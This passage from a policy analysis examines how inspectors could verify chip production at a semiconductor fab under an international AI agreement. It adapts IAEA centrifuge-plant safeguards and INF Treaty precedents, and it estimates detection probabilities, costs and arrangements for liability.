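| Screens and covers | Work with a size limit | Work if docking ports stay visible |
| Wall ports | Work where the view is clear | Could help count carriers, but not identify the chips |
| Sealed instruments | Work | Work if they count carriers |
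| Cap on visits | Works | Fails without continuous instruments |

The two-hour deadline should apply to inspectors' arrival at the first scanner, because an operator could otherwise let them into the building on time and then keep them waiting. Gowning can take half an hour, which leaves staff about 90 minutes to clear the route.

Fixed routes need more change. In a centrifuge plant, the illicit connections that inspectors look for would be in the cascade hall, but an undeclared scanner could be in a room that the route misses. Suppose the example fab has 12 other rooms large enough to hold a scanner, and inspectors choose three of them at random on each visit. If one room holds an undeclared scanner that stays there all year, the chance of finding it is

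1 − (1 − 3/12)^4 ≈ 68 percent

after four visits, and 97 percent after 12. The operator would expose only three extra rooms each time, though one of them might contain its next process.

Covers would also work well in a fab if the agreement guarantees that inspectors can see a few listed items. At Resende, these were the pipes and connections. On a scanner, they would be the serial number, the seal across the floor mounting and, if inspectors are counting wafers, the ports where carriers dock.

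Wall ports, which Gordon and colleagues considered for a centrifuge plant, may suit fabs better. A camera behind a sealed window sheds no particles into the cleanroom, and a technician can service it without gowning. Gordon and colleagues also proposed putting lasers in the camera housings to measure the distance to reflectors on the cranes. Inspectors could use the same method, with a reflector on each scanner, to check that nobody had moved it. However, a large tool could block the view, and according to the IAEA guidance, cameras need reliable light day and night. Cutting a port into a working cleanroom would create dust, so operators would probably add ports only during construction or a major refit.

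Plant staff could repair sealed instruments by replacing whole sealed modules, as Gordon and colleagues suggested for centrifuge plants, so inspectors would enter the scanner bay less often. The instruments could send their data to a locked room on site, and Durst and colleagues suggest setting aside about 4 by 4 metres for the IAEA's equipment. The instruments would have to detect something other than radiation, such as carriers docking. Inspectors could test a carrier counter by having staff send a known number of carriers past it.

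The IAEA guidance recommends that a seal's attachment point be part of the original structure, because someone could remove a part welded on later without breaking the seal. Inspectors would therefore need ASML's help to seal a scanner properly.

The last measure, a cap on visits, depends on how long a violation lasts. An undeclared scanner might stay in place for six months while staff installed and used it. Using the same formula as for centrifuge plants, the chance that at least one of four random visits falls in that time is

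1 − (1 − 180/365)^4 ≈ 93 percent

If the operator instead exceeds its production cap for one week, even 12 visits have only a 21 percent chance of overlapping with that week. A fab agreement could also cap the hours for which inspectors may stop tools. This would fit a principle in the preamble to the IAEA's protocol with Britain, that the "frequency and intensity" of the agency's activities should be kept to the minimum consistent with their purpose. Visits to investigate an anomaly should not count towards either cap, or an operator could use up the allowance early and cheat for the rest of the year.

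### Where the comparison with centrifuges breaks down

**Wafers don't emit radiation that inspectors could use to identify them.** No sensor outside a closed carrier can distinguish an AI chip from a phone chip, whereas a detector outside a pipe can show that uranium is highly enriched. Wafers also leave no equivalent of uranium dust for inspectors to find later. Scher and colleagues concede that monitoring chip production is more complicated than monitoring missiles because it is hard to tell from a chip's appearance what it does.

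One possible substitute is the size of the chips. The number that fit on a wafer is approximately

N = π(d/2)² / S − πd / √(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one chip. On a 300-millimetre wafer, an 800-square-millimetre chip gives about 65 chips, while a 100-square-millimetre chip gives about 640. Staff could open a carrier in a clean enclosure and let inspectors photograph a finished wafer at a resolution too low to show circuits. The photograph would still show the grid of chips. A wafer with hundreds of small chips could pass, while one with fewer than 100 would need a closer look.

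This test is weaker than the one for uranium. Some large chips have nothing to do with AI, and a designer could build an AI processor from several small chips joined during packaging. The test would catch an operator that secretly made existing large AI chips, but not one that had designed its products to pass.

**Customers and equipment makers own some of a fab's secrets.** An enrichment plant can often settle its facility attachment with just its government and the IAEA, but a fab that did the same might breach its contracts with ASML or a chip designer. These companies could approve the parts of the attachment that concern them before the first visit. ASML could specify which panels inspectors may seal, and a chip designer could give the inspecting agency a reference design directly, so that the fab never has to hand it over. Each additional party could also delay the agreement. The drafters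 could reduce this risk by having inspectors check something that does not involve the company's secrets, such as a wafer count.

**An AI agreement may be between rivals.** The six countries in the centrifuge talks were mostly allies with their own centrifuge programmes, yet Menzel writes that the project took two and a half years of intensive study. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead their proposed agreement. Even if inspectors from both countries visited each other's fabs equally often, the country with the more advanced process would have more to lose and less to learn.

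The Cold War suggests that rivals can come to accept inspections in stages. Soviet objections to on-site inspection hindered arms control, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), and agreements in the early 1970s relied on satellites and other methods that did not require entry. By 1987 the two sides had agreed to inspect each other's intermediate-range missile sites. Baker points out that they did this before extending inspections to long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher. Rivals could likewise begin with exit monitoring or sealed counters and add visits to scanner bays later.

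An agency could also help protect trade secrets by sending inspectors from countries that make no advanced chips, and a state could reject a proposed inspector, as Britain can under its protocol. For AI data centres, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests limiting visits to checking whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring equipment. In a fab, the same limit would let inspectors check a carrier counter without examining the scanner beside it.

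These measures make access among rivals easier, but some information may still be too sensitive to share. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative concludes that AI agreements resembling historical ones should be roughly as verifiable as those were, but warns that a method that works for low-sensitivity data can be impractical for state secrets. Counting scanners is probably closer to handling low-sensitivity data, while inspecting a recipe is probably closer to handling state secrets.

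### Four ways to inspect the example fab

The table compares a year under four possible arrangements, leaving out equipment, travel and training. The revenue figure uses the simple formula for stopped scanners, which gives $136,000 an hour, and the labour figure uses the earlier assumption of two inspectors and two escorts.

| Arrangement | EUV tool-hours stopped | Revenue at risk | Person-hours | Main thing it fails to verify |
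|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly visits that stop each EUV scanner for an hour | 240 | Up to $32.6 million | About 1,130 | Output between visits |
| Four visits that stop nothing | 0 | $0 | About 253 | Output, and alterations inside scanners |
| Fixed cameras and seals, with one visit during maintenance | 0, if restarts are on time | $0 | About 80 | Output, and most scanner interiors |
| Monitoring one exit from outside | 0 | $0, if shipments are on time | 17,520 | What happens inside the fab |

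None of the four identifies the chips unless inspectors can also examine samples.

Monthly stops are the most expensive arrangement for the operator:

20 scanners × 12 visits × 1 hour = 240 tool-hours

240 × $136,000 = $32.6 million

With the faster scanners and higher wafer price in the updated example, revenue at risk rises to $52.8 million. If the contribution margin is 80 percent and the fab recovers half the lost output, its actual loss is about $13 million in the simple example and $21 million in the updated one. All these figures assume that every scanner is a bottleneck running at its rated speed.

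For that money, inspectors could read each scanner's software version and watch it process test wafers. An hour is too short to open an EUV scanner, which takes about 10 hours. Inspectors would also learn little about what the machine did during the other 729 hours of an average month. The arrangement therefore puts the most production at risk without answering the question about output.

Four visits without stops would take about 253 person-hours (4 × 63.3). The operator would supply half of these, at a cost of about $12,700 a year. Inspectors could count all 80 scanners, check their seals and look into a few other rooms. They could miss an upgrade inside a scanner or illicit production that left no visible change. This arrangement may be enough for a treaty that limits only the number of scanners.

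Cameras and seals would keep watch between visits, so inspectors might need to come only once a year. The estimate of 80 person-hours allows for checking all 80 scanners and spending two extra hours at each of two EUV scanners, assuming that staff have already opened both for maintenance. If the operator had altered five of the 20, and the two open machines were a random pair, inspectors would have a 45 percent chance of seeing at least one altered scanner:

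1 − (15/20 × 14/19) ≈ 45 percent

If the operator chose which machines to service that day, the chance could be zero, so inspectors should choose the date.

Exit monitoring would reveal the least about the manufacturing process. The model is the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which for 13 years let inspectors check large vehicles leaving certain former missile plants. Scher and colleagues note that the inspectors could not enter the plants.

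A fab would be harder to monitor from outside than a missile plant, because wafers are much easier to carry out unnoticed. Inspectors would also be looking for something that the plant is normally allowed to ship. At 50,000 wafers a month, about 67 full carriers would leave the example fab every day. Inspectors would have to count them and watch every exit people use, as well as the loading docks. Keeping two inspectors at one exit around the clock would take 2 × 8,760 = 17,520 hours of work a year, about 69 times the labour of four visits inside.

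Random checks could reduce the work of inspection. The operator would file its daily totals before it knew which wafers inspectors would check, as enrichment plants do with their mailbox declarations. Baker suggests that data centres and storage sites hold chips for a minimum period before shipping them, so that inspectors have a chance to examine them. If the example fab held each finished wafer for one extra day, it would have about $33 million of additional stock at any time, which would cost about $3.3 million a year to finance at 10 percent annual interest.

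Even a perfect exit count would miss wafers stored inside the building and an undeclared scanner being prepared for later use. Exit monitoring therefore works best with a few visits inside. Sealed carrier counters would give inspectors a second measure of production without stopping a scanner. Ilhan and colleagues similarly conclude that no single technique is sufficient to protect chips from tampering during manufacture, and that the strictest checks should go to the most important chips.

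### How the terms could go wrong

An operator could cite contamination to delay a visit without openly refusing it. The agreement should specify who measures the air, which contamination limit applies and how long a closure may last before the fallback begins. Inspectors will rarely need to wait at a closed bay, because they can start with scanners elsewhere and return later. If closures keep coinciding with visits, the agreement could treat them as refusals. An annual allowance, such as 12 hours of contamination delays, would reduce the need to prove what the operator intended.

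Screens can also hide what inspectors came to find. The size limit helps with scanners, but a fab contains thousands of objects large enough to hide a wafer carrier. Inspectors could choose a few covers at random and ask staff to lift them. If 40 covers were large enough to hide a carrier and one of them did, lifting four would give inspectors a 10 percent chance of finding it on each visit. Over 12 visits the chance would rise to about 72 percent, if the operator hid something every time and did not learn which covers inspectors would choose. An undeclared scanner is harder to hide this way because it also needs power, cooling water and, for EUV, a large laser outside the screened area.

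Logs need an outside check because the operator produces them. Durst and colleagues write that if an operator and the IAEA share an instrument, the agency must still be able to verify it independently. Inspectors at enrichment plants can test the operator's scale with their own portable scale, or connect to a separate signal output. At a fab, the closest equivalent would be a sealed counter that inspectors compare with the scanner's log. The operator must not control the counter, but it need not be more precise than the log. If the log shows 1,000 carriers and the counter shows 1,050, the operator has to explain the other 50.

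The counter can fail too. Gordon and colleagues considered encrypting data so that inspectors could identify its source, and noted that several detectors with overlapping coverage may be harder to tamper with. A fab could put counters at both the scanner and the exit. To hide production, an operator would then have to make the two records agree, allowing for the months between them.

Disputes over damage would be difficult because wafers fail even when nobody visits. In the earlier example, the fab loses about 4 percent of the wafers it starts. Suppose 1,000 wafers are in the scanner bay during an inspection. The operator would expect to lose 40 of them anyway, with a standard deviation of

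√(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 6.2 wafers

An extra loss of 12 wafers, worth $240,000, would be just within two standard deviations and could easily be due to chance. Real failures often occur in groups, so the normal variation is probably larger. For better evidence, both sides could measure particles and record each scanner's test results before and after a visit. They should also allow at least three months for claims, because some damage may not appear until staff test the finished wafers.

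The nuclear and chemical weapons agreements offer limited guidance on who should pay. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the agency reimburses extraordinary expenses resulting from its specific requests only if it agreed to do so beforehand. A fab agreement could similarly have the operator pay for ordinary escorts and the inspecting agency pay for stops beyond the agreed number of tool-hours. The two sides could fix the hourly payment in advance, so the operator would not have to reveal its margins after each stop. The agency would pay for damage its inspectors caused by breaking the agreed rules, and the operator would bear losses caused by its own staff.

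Leaks are harder to compensate. The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex exempts the OPCW from liability when its staff breach confidentiality. Chipmakers might reject a similar rule, because a former inspector could probably never repay the value of a stolen process. But an agency that accepted unlimited liability could face a claim for hundreds of millions of dollars over a leak it could not trace.

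As a compromise, member states could pay into a compensation fund with a fixed limit, and a neutral panel could decide claims. The panel could compare the leaked material with the inspectors' records. If a leaked recipe came from a screen that was off during every visit, the inspectors were probably not the source. Inspectors should remain bound by confidentiality after they leave the agency, and their home countries should agree to prosecute breaches. The agreement would also need a procedure for lifting an inspector's legal immunity, because otherwise the operator might identify the person responsible and still be unable to bring a case.
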